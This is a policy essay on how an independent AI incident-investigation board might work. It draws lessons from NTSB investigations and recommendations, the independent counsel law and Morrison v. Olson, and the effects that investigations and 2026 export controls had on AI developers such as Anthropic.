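The NTSB's conclusion, called the "probable cause", is its members' best explanation of why an accident happened, usually with a list of contributing factors. It does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the board does not have to prove its conclusion as a prosecutor would. Courts keep the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. In *Joshi v. NTSB*, a federal appeals court also ruled that judges cannot review the board's findings of cause. In *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, Green and Pounian (2016) object that victims can neither take part in an investigation nor get an independent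 review of it afterwards. Both are lawyers at a firm that represents crash victims, but the imbalance they describe is real, since the companies involved help to establish the facts.

The board accepts petitions to reconsider its findings. An AI board should accept such petitions from victims as well as developers, and give each one to staff who did not work on the original case.

The wording of a probable cause can matter a lot to a company. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after the pilot's use of the rudder put too much strain on the tail. The board's staff listed the airline's pilot training ahead of the design of the Airbus aircraft's rudder controls. In a split vote, the members reversed the order, which suited the airline because it shifted weight from the training to the design.

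Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the board during the investigation, said both companies had lobbied the members intensely, which delayed the work but did not change the outcome. The new order could also be defended on the grounds that it matched the new recommendations in the final report, and that the board had already made its recommendations on training. Two members dissented, arguing that the change played down the role of training in the pilot's actions. The Congressional Research Service warned that even the appearance of successful lobbying could reduce public trust in the board.

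RAND recommended a fuller statement of causes, and an AI board would have good reason to adopt one. The statement could list the causes at each level without ranking them, which would leave companies less to dispute. Board members who disagreed could attach their reasons. The developer's reply should appear with the report, but the board should set a deadline for it so that the company cannot delay publication. Members should also have to publish a record of any contact they have with the companies while a case is open.

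### How often recommendations lead to action

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations. Recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed, according to its annual report. The rate was similar in 2007, at 83%. This is a good record for an agency that can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

The definition makes the figure look somewhat better, though. The board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and it counts alternative solutions as well as the ones it asked for. The figure also leaves out open recommendations, of which the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 1,143 at the end of September 2025. If all of them counted as failures, the rate would fall to roughly 75%.

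In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. In aviation the numbers were 17 and 8, a success rate of 68%. A single year is a small sample, but it shows that results in one industry can be weaker than the overall average.

The rate also counts easy and difficult changes equally. In 2025 a ferry and tour-boat association satisfied one recommendation by telling its members about a fire and its lessons. A recommendation to put new equipment in thousands of aircraft counts the same. The board can also raise its rate by asking for less. In the early 2000s it began to work more closely with transport agencies when drafting recommendations, and critics feared that this would weaken the recommendations.

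Regulators act on some recommendations quickly. In 2022, investigators found that a small locking part might be missing or badly fitted on DHC-3 light aircraft. Within a week of the board's urgent recommendation, the FAA ordered operators to inspect their planes, according to the NTSB's *On FAA Reauthorization* (2023). The inspection was cheap, the danger was obvious, and the regulator could order it immediately.

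### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Five weeks later, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB completed its investigation a year after the crash, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

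Since 2008 the board had recommended that aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. This was one of the most important recommendations, but the FAA had not required the equipment. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required it for aircraft in busy airspace. The Pentagon first supported the bill but withdrew its support days before the House took it up, citing costs and security risks.

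In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that its fast-track procedure required, according to Roll Call's *Senate aviation safety bill rejected by House*. Opponents argued that the bill dealt with only one of the board's major recommendations and tied pilots to a single technology. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it would have saved lives and that the FAA had had more than two decades to act.

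House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which left more of the details to the FAA. The NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of that bill and its own recommendations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*. House leaders then met with the board and rewrote the text. The board said in its March 2026 *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* that the actions the new version required would address its recommendations once agencies completed them.

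The House passed the revised bill 396 to 10 in April. The victims' families still objected because some of the technology it relied on was not ready to install and they expected airlines to ask for more time, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

On 17 November, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that already broadcast their position. The negotiators had not yet agreed on the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the ROTOR Act, hoped to pass the final bill before the current Congress ends.

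The NTSB's report clearly influenced Congress. But the recommendation had already been pending for 17 years when the crash happened, and bereaved families lobbied for it at the Capitol. An AI board that investigated a near miss would have no bereaved families to lobby for its recommendations. The Pentagon might also resist them if the armed forces used the model.

### Giving recommendations more force

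Congress could make recommendations harder to ignore without letting the board punish anyone. The simplest way is to require an answer by a deadline. Government agencies already have 90 days to respond to the NTSB, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law. An AI law should put the same duty on developers, since many recommendations would be addressed to them. The chief executive could sign the answer, which would say what the company will do and by when, or why it refuses. Two weeks should be enough for urgent recommendations.

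Refusing a recommendation should remain legal because the board will sometimes be wrong. The NTSB wanted airlines to put children under two in their own safety seats. The FAA objected that some parents would drive to avoid buying another ticket, and that driving is arguably more dangerous than flying. An AI board could recommend a test so long that it delays a fix for another fault. A company should face a fine only if it gives no answer or a false one, and the attorney general should have to ask a court to impose it.

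But a deadline doesn't guarantee action. The transport department has to report to Congress every year on how it responds to the NTSB. In 2006, Congress also made the FAA explain why it had not carried out the board's most wanted improvements. In 2008, the board first recommended ADS-B In, but the FAA still did not require it.

Tracking recommendations publicly would add some pressure. The board could publish each recommendation, the company's answer and its own assessment of progress, and check a sample of the repairs instead of relying on the company's word. Customers, insurers and journalists could then compare developers. The NTSB tracked its recommendations in this way when it compared them with the ALERT Act, which worked partly because the NTSB said exactly what was missing. But tracking would have less effect on a developer whose customers don't care about the fault.

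The strongest option is to require a regulator to act on the board's recommendations or explain why it won't. If the board recommended an industry-wide change, the regulator would have perhaps six months to start making the change mandatory or publish its reasons for refusing. A court could order a regulator that missed the deadline to decide, and could reject its reasons if it had ignored the board's evidence, but the court would not choose the policy. In Europe, the AI Office could have this duty. The United States has no general AI regulator, so Congress would have to give the duty to an existing agency or create a new one.

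The three measures work best together. A developer can fix its own test environment after a recommendation, but only a regulator can make other developers fix theirs.

### Staff and time

The NTSB's budget gives a rough idea of what an AI board would cost. Its office for railway, pipeline and hazardous-materials accidents is the most useful comparison, because its 21 reports in 2025 included several detailed studies of how companies managed risk. The office had the equivalent of 45 full-time staff, so each report took about 2.1 staff-years, or 94 staff-weeks at 44 working weeks a year. The earlier example of an opening rule used a figure of only 40 staff-weeks, so screening cases first would save more work than that example suggested.

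Investigators also need laboratories, lawyers and managers. The NTSB had 421 full-time staff, of whom 218 worked in its four investigating offices and 203 worked elsewhere, so it had nearly one other employee for each person in those offices. It spent $143.8 million, or about $342,000 per employee.

The table applies these figures to two caseloads. The smaller one is a guess at how many cases a new board might open in its first years, and the larger one comes from the earlier example. Each preliminary inquiry takes four staff-weeks. The computing for each full investigation costs $400,000, which is the value of the model use that OpenAI gave METR.

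| | Smaller caseload | Larger caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations a year | 6 | 22 |
| Preliminary inquiries a year | 25 | 90 |
| Staff for full investigations | 13 | 47 |
| Staff for preliminary inquiries | 2 | 8 |
| Other staff | 14 | 52 |
| Total staff | 29 | 107 |
| Cost of staff and offices | $10.0 million | $36.5 million |
| Computing | $2.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Total cost a year | $12.4 million | $45.3 million |

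The smaller estimate is probably too low. The NTSB's members and their aides alone number 14, which would use up the small board's whole allowance for support. A minimum of 40 people, at a cost of about $16 million including computing, would be safer. AI specialists may also cost more than railway investigators.

The larger estimate is close to the budget of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which makes safety recommendations about the government's nuclear weapons sites. For 2027, the White House requested $45 million and 120 staff for the board, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026).

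Money alone would not make the reports timely. The NTSB took more than 17 months to report on the Boeing panel and about two years on each of three railway and pipeline accidents. At the end of 2025, its railway and pipeline office had 39 significant investigations open. At 21 reports a year, the office would need about 22 months to finish them, even with no new investigations. But it had sent investigators to 32 new accidents that year, so the backlog was likely to grow. A backlog can get worse still when a board is also short of members, as the Chemical Safety Board's did.

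Two years is too long for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. An AI board could aim to publish the basic facts within 60 days and a final report within a year, and issue urgent recommendations whenever it finds a danger that needs action sooner. The Potomac investigation roughly kept to such a schedule, though it was the NTSB's most prominent case. To finish most cases within a year, a board that can complete 22 investigations annually should have no more than about 22 open at once. At that limit, the members should have to close a case or ask Congress for more staff before opening another.

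## What the American independent counsel showed about unchecked discretion

An AI board that needs nobody's consent could pursue one company for years because its staff dislike the company or cannot admit they have found little. Congress faced this problem with the independent counsels, whom judges appointed from outside the government under a 1978 law. The president could not dismiss them at will, and their budgets had no limit.

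### Choosing a case and choosing a defendant

Prosecutorial discretion is an investigator's or prosecutor's freedom to choose whom to pursue, for what, and when to stop. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, gave the classic warning about it in *The Federal Prosecutor* (1940), a speech to the chief prosecutors of the federal districts. He told them that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not pursue every probable violation of federal law, so they had to choose their cases. He said they should choose those with the most flagrant offence, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof.

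But a prosecutor who chooses cases also chooses whom to prosecute. Jackson said the law books list so many crimes that a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone. He thought abuse was most likely when a prosecutor started with someone he disliked, or with an unpopular group, and then looked for an offence. Vague offences made this easier. Prosecutors had clear standards for murder and theft but none for "subversive activities", which officeholders could stretch to cover anyone who wanted to replace them.

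Several ordinary checks limit this freedom. A prosecutor with a fixed budget who spends a year on a weak case has to neglect stronger ones, and his superiors will notice. Those superiors answer to an elected president, so voters can punish an administration whose prosecutors behave badly. Jackson thought the best protection was perhaps the prosecutor's own sense of fair play. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) describes a recent essay in which Hagan Scotten, a former federal prosecutor, argues that Jackson's principles, when lawyers follow them, work better than the department's written rules. But legislators cannot write good character into a statute, and Congress weakened most of the other checks when it created the independent counsel.

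### How the 1978 law worked

Congress had a good reason to do so, because the president controls federal prosecutors and can end an inquiry into his own circle. In 1875 President Grant fired the first special prosecutor, John Henderson, seven months into a tax fraud inquiry that had reached Grant's private secretary. Congress finally acted after President Nixon fired the Watergate prosecutor in 1973, as Keating, Still and colleagues recount in *Balancing Independence and Accountability* (2021).

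The independent counsel provisions were part of the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, which Congress amended several times. *Independent Counsel Provisions* (Maskell, 1998) explains the final version, from 1994. A case started when the attorney general received information that a senior official had committed a federal crime, and almost any federal crime qualified. The Act covered the president, the vice president, cabinet members, senior staff at the White House and the Justice Department, the heads of the CIA and the IRS, and the leaders of the president's election campaign. The attorney general could also use the procedure for anyone else if the Justice Department had a conflict of interest in investigating them.

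The attorney general had 30 days to decide whether the information was specific and came from a credible source. If so, or if the 30 days ran out without a decision, a preliminary investigation began. It could last up to 90 days, and judges could extend it once by 60. During this stage the attorney general could not issue subpoenas, convene a grand jury or offer witnesses immunity, because Congress did not want someone with a conflict of interest to shape the case. The attorney general also could not close a case on the grounds that the official had lacked criminal intent unless the evidence for that was clear and convincing.

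The standard for seeking an independent counsel was low. The attorney general had to request one if there were reasonable grounds to believe that more investigation was warranted, or if the deadline passed without a decision. Without subpoenas, the attorney general must have found it hard to learn enough to rule out a crime. An AI board that can demand records during its preliminary inquiry would be better able to drop a weak case.

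The first two investigations under the Act concerned claims that two of President Carter's aides had used cocaine. The Justice Department would not normally have prosecuted such a case even if the claims were true, and neither investigation led to charges. In 1983 Congress let the attorney general take the department's usual policy into account.

A panel of three federal judges, whom the chief justice chose for two-year terms, then appointed the counsel and defined the subject of the investigation. The counsel could pursue that subject, related matters, and crimes that arose from the investigation, such as perjury or destroying evidence. Before the counsel could pursue an unrelated matter, the attorney general had to ask the judges to widen the case. No court could review an attorney general's decision not to ask for a counsel.

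Within the subject of the investigation, the counsel had all the powers of the Justice Department. A permanent appropriation with no upper limit funded the work, although from 1994 Congress imposed rules on pay, travel and office space. Only the attorney general could remove a counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity, and the counsel could challenge the removal in court. The judges could close an office that had finished its work. From 1994 they had to consider doing so after two years, again after another two, and then every year.

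At the end of an investigation, the counsel had to write a detailed report that explained any decision not to prosecute, and the judges could publish it. The counsel also had to tell the House of Representatives about substantial and credible information that might justify impeachment.

### Morrison v. Olson

The constitutional challenge came from Theodore Olson, a Justice Department lawyer in the Reagan administration. In 1983 he testified to a House subcommittee during a dispute over documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. The majority on the House Judiciary Committee later suggested that his testimony was false and misleading. The attorney general asked for a counsel, and the judges eventually appointed Alexia Morrison. When she subpoenaed Olson and two others, they argued that the law was unconstitutional and that she therefore had no authority.

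In *Morrison v. Olson*, the Supreme Court (1988) upheld the law by seven votes to one. Congress may let courts appoint "inferior officers", and Chief Justice William Rehnquist classed Morrison as one because her job was temporary, covered a limited subject and gave her no role in making policy. He accepted that prosecution is an executive function, but saw no need for the president to be able to dismiss such a prosecutor at will. The attorney general could still remove her for good cause, and the judges could appoint her only if he asked. Congress had also not taken any executive power for itself.

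Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, wrote that the Constitution gave the president all of the executive power, not just some of it (National Constitution Center, *Morrison v. Olson*). He also raised a practical objection, asking whether the law invited the abuse that Jackson had described (The Christian Science Monitor, *Justice Scalia's Strong Words on the Independent Counsel Act*).

An ordinary prosecutor drops a weak case partly because other cases are waiting. An independent counsel had one target and no fixed limit on time or money, so nothing forced her to drop a weak one. Scalia also warned that lawyers willing to leave their careers indefinitely to investigate one named person might already want that person convicted. If they behaved unfairly, voters would have nobody to punish, because the president had neither chosen the counsel nor kept control of her.

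Morrison closed her investigation in March 1989, almost three years after the judges had appointed her predecessor. She found too little credible evidence that Olson had made false statements or obstructed justice, and she charged nobody.

### The record

The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* lists 20 investigations. Twelve ended without an indictment. Most of the other eight led to guilty pleas or convictions, often of aides, lobbyists or businesses. But only two of the original targets pleaded guilty or had convictions that survived appeal. Michael Deaver, a former aide to President Reagan, was convicted of perjury, and the housing secretary Henry Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. President Clinton later pardoned Cisneros.

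The law expired in June 1999, but counsels already at work could finish their cases. The total cost had reached $228.7 million by September 2005, with five investigations accounting for about 88% of it. Half of the 20 investigations cost less than $2.5 million each, and the 12 that ended without charges cost about $18 million together. The table shows the five most expensive cases and two cheaper ones.

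| Main subject | Counsel | Years to final report | Cost | Outcome for the main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Jordan, White House chief of staff | Christy | 0.5 | $0.2 million | No charges |
| Theodore Olson, Justice Department lawyer | McKay, then Morrison | 2.9 | $2.1 million | No charges |
| Oliver North and others, Iran-Contra affair | Walsh | 6.6 | $47.9 million | North's convictions did not survive his appeal |
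| Samuel Pierce, housing secretary | Adams, then Thompson | 8.7 | $29.4 million | No charges |
| Bill and Hillary Clinton, Whitewater and other matters | Starr, Ray, then Thomas | 7.6 | $73.6 million | No charges |
| Mike Espy, agriculture secretary | Smaltz | 6.4 | $25.2 million | Jury acquitted him on all counts |
| Henry Cisneros, housing secretary | Barrett | 9.2 | $24.4 million | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour |

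David Barrett's case comes closest to what Scalia feared. Barrett investigated false statements that Cisneros had allegedly made to the FBI during a background check. Cisneros pleaded guilty in September 1999 and paid a $10,000 fine, but Barrett did not file his final report until August 2004. The judges considered closing his office in June 2001 but decided against it, and they waited until March 2003 to tell him to do only what was needed to wind up. The regular reviews that Congress had added in 1994 therefore did little to speed up the case.

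### Iran-Contra and Whitewater

These totals are a poor measure of how well a counsel did the job. Lawrence Walsh investigated the Reagan administration's secret sale of arms to Iran and the use of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He charged 14 people, seven of whom pleaded guilty. But Congress had wanted answers quickly, so it gave John Poindexter, the former national security adviser, and his aide Oliver North immunity for their testimony at its hearings. That testimony tainted their trials. Appeals judges threw out all of Poindexter's convictions and one of North's, and Walsh dropped the other two charges against North.

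A third case collapsed because the CIA would not release classified information that the defendant needed. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six more defendants, two of them before trial. That left five people whose convictions were neither overturned nor pardoned. Decisions by Congress, the CIA and the president explain this low number at least as much as the strength of Walsh's evidence does. A safety board that protects its witnesses' testimony could spoil a later prosecution as Congress did, unless prosecutors can prove that their evidence came from elsewhere.

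The Whitewater investigation looks less successful when its convictions are compared with its purpose. Kenneth Starr took over the case in August 1994 to investigate the Clintons' links to a savings bank and a land company called Whitewater. The counsels obtained 14 guilty pleas and three convictions, and the governor of Arkansas was among the guilty. But in September 2000 Starr's successor, Robert Ray, announced that there was not enough evidence to prove that either of the Clintons had knowingly committed a crime in those dealings.

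By then the investigation had expanded four times. In 1996 it was extended to the firing of the White House travel staff, the misuse of FBI files, and a White House lawyer's testimony to Congress, none of which led to charges. In January 1998 Starr began to investigate whether former White House aide Monica Lewinsky or others had obstructed a lawsuit against the president. His report on that matter led the House to impeach Clinton, but the Senate acquitted him. On his last full day in office, Clinton admitted giving evasive and misleading answers in the lawsuit and accepted a five-year suspension of his law licence, and Ray did not prosecute him.

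The law provided a check on this growth by requiring the attorney general to agree to each new subject. But Janet Reno owed her job to Clinton, and a refusal would have looked like an attempt to protect him. Removing a counsel for good cause would have raised the same suspicion, and no attorney general ever did it. Judges did not reliably limit a counsel's reach either. A trial judge dismissed tax charges against Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official, as outside Starr's jurisdiction, but an appeals court reinstated them.

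The case was also slow to end. GAO, the congressional audit office, put its cost at $52 million by September 1999. The independent counsel's office spent more than another $21 million over the next six years, when the law was no longer in force.

Final reports could hurt people the counsels never charged. In 1988 James McKay wrote that Attorney General Edwin Meese had "probably violated the criminal law" in some instances but that no prosecution was warranted. Without a trial, Meese could not answer the accusation in court.

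### Why Congress let the law lapse

The law's defenders could fairly reply that clearing people was part of its purpose. In 1984 Jacob Stein had examined 11 earlier allegations against Meese, whom Reagan had nominated as attorney general, and found no basis for charges in any of them. He took less than six months and spent $312,000. The Justice Department, which Meese would lead if confirmed, could not have cleared him as convincingly. Officials who were not indicted could also apply to recover their lawyers' fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Attorneys' Fees Reimbursement Under the Independent Counsel Law* explains that those reviewing a claim had to consider whether the official would have faced each cost without the law.

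Critics sometimes blamed the Act for costs that any large investigation might have. For example, John Danforth, a special counsel who worked outside the Act, spent $15.5 million investigating the government's conduct during the deadly 1993 siege at Waco, Texas.

But each party turned against the law after counsels had investigated its own officials. Four days before the 1992 election, Walsh's office filed a new charge against Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, and cited notes that seemed to contradict President Bush's account of the affair. Republicans were furious, and the law lapsed that December. Congress revived it in 1994, and counsels then investigated Clinton, five of his cabinet secretaries and a White House official. In 1999 both Reno and Starr advised Congress not to renew it. Many members had concluded, according to Keating and colleagues, that the law placed too few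 checks on investigators, and Congress let it expire on 30 June.

Keating and colleagues propose bringing back the independent counsel law in revised form. Judges would appoint a counsel recommended by the attorney general, approve every change in the scope of the case, and review any dismissal before it took effect. The attorney general would supervise the counsel but would have to tell Congress about each step he blocked. These changes would make the attorney general's conflict of interest less dangerous. But Keating and colleagues reject fixed time limits as impractical, so ending a case like Barrett's would still depend on someone deciding that it had gone on long enough.

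### The special counsel regulations

In 1999 the Justice Department replaced the law with regulations that let the attorney general decide whether to appoint a special counsel, choose the person, define the subject and review the budget every year. The special counsel works without day-to-day supervision, but the attorney general can block a step that breaks badly with the department's normal practice. Congress learns of any veto when the investigation ends. The attorney general can also dismiss the special counsel for misconduct or other good cause. The final report is confidential, and the attorney general decides how much of it to publish.

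According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), both systems tried to balance independence against accountability. The regulations restored most of the ordinary checks on a prosecutor but also brought back the conflict of interest. When Robert Mueller finished his investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, Attorney General William Barr released his own summary within days, but the public waited several weeks for a redacted version of the report. Keating and colleagues note that Mueller, among others, thought the summary made the findings look better for President Trump than they were. The regulations are also the Justice Department's own rules, so a future attorney general can change them without asking Congress.

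### What carries over to AI developers

The independent counsel was created because an attorney general who investigates the president has a conflict of interest. An attorney general who investigates OpenAI usually has no such conflict, unless the government bought the model, tested it before release or helped to build it. Such cases may become common, since the executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their models.

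In other cases, an AI board still needs some protection from political pressure, but not an unlimited budget or a staff that answers to nobody.

The danger of having a single target applies fully to a board that investigates AI developers, because there are only a few frontier developers and a new board might spend most of its first two years on one famous breach. Its staff could then resemble an independent counsel's office for that company, especially if they had left good jobs because they were worried about what the company was doing. A steady caseload gives a board a reason to end an investigation, as it does an ordinary prosecutor, and a cap on open cases would strengthen that reason.

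Jackson's point about technical violations applies, if anything, more strongly to a large AI company than to a private citizen. The company's records include years of staff messages, millions of logged actions and many public promises about safety. Someone who set out to find fault with the company would almost certainly find a broken promise in them. Terms such as "loss of control" can be stretched as far as "subversive activities" could in 1940. It is therefore more important to tie each case to a defined event, and whoever approves a wider inquiry should be able to refuse without seeming to protect a friend.

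The independent counsels' record also shows that an investigation can give rise to new offences. Deaver was convicted of perjury, not of the lobbying that had started the case. The staff of an AI board might likewise be tempted to count a referral for lying or destroying records as a success even when they had failed to explain the accident.

A safety board is less dangerous than a prosecutor in one respect, because it cannot charge anyone. But it can still publish a damaging judgement that no court will test, as McKay did with Meese. This is another reason to print the developer's reply with the report.

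A president could also use several agencies against a single company, as Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution for a new crime announced by a third. An AI board that the president controlled would be one more agency he could use this way.

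### What remains of Morrison

*Slaughter* lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, but it did not expressly overrule *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service identifies *Morrison* as the main source of an exception for inferior officers who have limited duties and make no policy.

The reasoning behind *Morrison* has less support. Lawfare explains that Rehnquist had asked whether a limit on removal would impede the president in performing his constitutional duty. The Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* reasoned instead from the premise that the president holds all executive power. It cited *Morrison* mainly as evidence that the older precedent on independent agencies had been weakening, and it quoted Scalia's dissent with approval. The current justices might well overrule *Morrison* if asked to rule on it, but until they do, lower courts must follow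 it in cases that closely match its facts.

*Morrison* gives an AI investigator the most protection from removal when judges appoint the investigator temporarily for one narrow case, but that arrangement is how Barrett came to spend nine years investigating Cisneros. Members of a standing board would have other cases to work on, but they would probably count as principal officers, whom *Slaughter* does not protect from removal by the president.

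Congress could try to combine the two by giving removal protection only to the board's chief investigator, as an inferior officer. The president could still dismiss the members, and a court might strike down the protection. But while the protection lasted, the president could not easily fire the person running an investigation, and the members could tell that person to move on to the next case.

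## What opening an investigation does to a company and to politics

An investigation can hurt a company long before anyone knows whether the company did something wrong, just as independent counsel investigations hurt officials who were never charged. An investigation can also help a politician who wants to look tough on AI. Members of an AI board will know this when they vote on whether to open a case, and knowing it could make them too eager or too timid.

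### Costs to the company

Lawyers' fees are the most predictable cost, but a frontier developer can easily afford them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Senior staff's time is scarcer than money. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company's technical staff met officials almost every day at first, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The people in those meetings may be the ones needed to fix the fault. Investigators can take up less of their time by reading the logs first and asking only about the event named in the opening decision.

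Customers may also leave or put off buying. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned investors that a dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in their listing documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of a real loss. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, despite the dispute and the June restrictions. Revenue might have grown faster without them, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

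Rivals gain any customers the company loses, and they may also be the ones who made the complaint. The June restrictions followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon sells its own AI models but has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to harm and to help the company. A board should accept evidence from competitors, who are often best able to find a fault, but it should say publicly where the evidence came from.

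A company that wants the uncertainty to end may settle even a weak case against it. The pressure to settle is probably greatest just before the company sells shares or raises money, when it can't wait years for a court to decide. A developer could not settle with a safety board, because the board has no fine to negotiate over. But the developer might still settle with an attorney general who had opened a separate case about the same event.

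### How investors react

The best evidence on how investors react to an investigation comes from the SEC, the American financial markets regulator, which usually keeps its investigations secret but lets companies disclose them. The finance researcher David Solomon and his colleagues compared companies that disclosed an SEC fraud investigation with companies that kept theirs secret. After two months, the shares of those that disclosed had done 6.74% worse, and after a year the gap was 12.67%, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC Investigating Your Company For Fraud?*. The gap appeared whatever the outcome of the investigation. Chief executives who disclosed were also 13.8 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs within two years.

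If Anthropic's shares fell by the same 12.67%, the loss would be far larger than any fine. The company was worth about $1.6 trillion shortly after its listing, so it would lose roughly $200 billion in value. The largest percentage fine for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act is 3% of annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue.

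That comparison probably exaggerates the danger. A fraud investigation makes investors doubt a company's accounts, whereas an investigation into a model's behaviour usually doesn't. The companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems than the ones that stayed silent. And an AI board would often open a case after the incident was public, when investors had already reacted to much of the bad news.

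Anthropic's experience in 2026 also suggests a smaller effect. After the June order, a contract that tracks the company's expected share price fell 3.7%, according to Malwa's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, but traders had only $8.6 million at stake in it. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch barely changed its central estimate of the company's value, about $1.1 trillion, though it judged very bad outcomes more likely.

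In October the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic about safety incidents. A month later, investors ordered about eight times as many shares as the company offered in its IPO, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). Anthropic raised $93.5 billion, the most of any listing on record. The shares fell about 10% on their second day, but a fund manager quoted in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) blamed the market rather than the company. A smaller developer in the middle of raising money might have suffered more, since one nervous investor can delay a private funding round.

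Keeping an investigation secret also does harm. Only SEC staff, the company's senior managers and its outside lawyers normally know about an SEC investigation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020), and the company does not have to tell its shareholders. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2020) found that insiders sold far more shares than usual during the undisclosed investigations that ended worst, avoiding losses that fell on the buyers instead. The researchers had data on nearly 13,000 investigations, according to Foster School of Business' *Undisclosed Investigations*. *Jumping Ship* (Holzman, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that chief executives were also more likely to leave while the public did not know about an investigation.

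These findings matter more for AI now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and OpenAI has indicated it may list in 2027. A developer's managers will learn of an investigation when the board orders them to preserve evidence. From that day until the board announces or closes the investigation, the law should bar everyone at the company who knows about it from trading the company's shares.

### The June 2026 export controls

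Governments can also hurt a company without investigating it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

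Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had not given specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

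The government gave broader reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a copy that Reuters saw. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that he cited the relevant laws but did not explain why these restrictions were necessary (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused senior officials' request to withdraw the models voluntarily.

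*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the dispute ended. White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get round its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos again, and it withdrew the order completely on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported bypass. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

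Many people suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. But officials had some reason to act quickly if they believed the public could use a powerful hacking tool. They also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so Anthropic was not their only target. No independent body examined the bypass, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution, an overreaction or a punishment.

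The order also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A board could have supplied some of those facts by testing the bypass and publishing the results, although this might have taken several days. An emergency order that expired after a week or two unless officials published evidence for it would have given both sides some protection.

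### The FTC and Media Matters

The clearest recent case of retaliation involves Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the press. In May 2025, after it had published an article critical of Elon Musk and his social network, X, the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, the FTC wanted all of Media Matters' studies of advertising on social media, the data and code behind them, its regular financial statements, and its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

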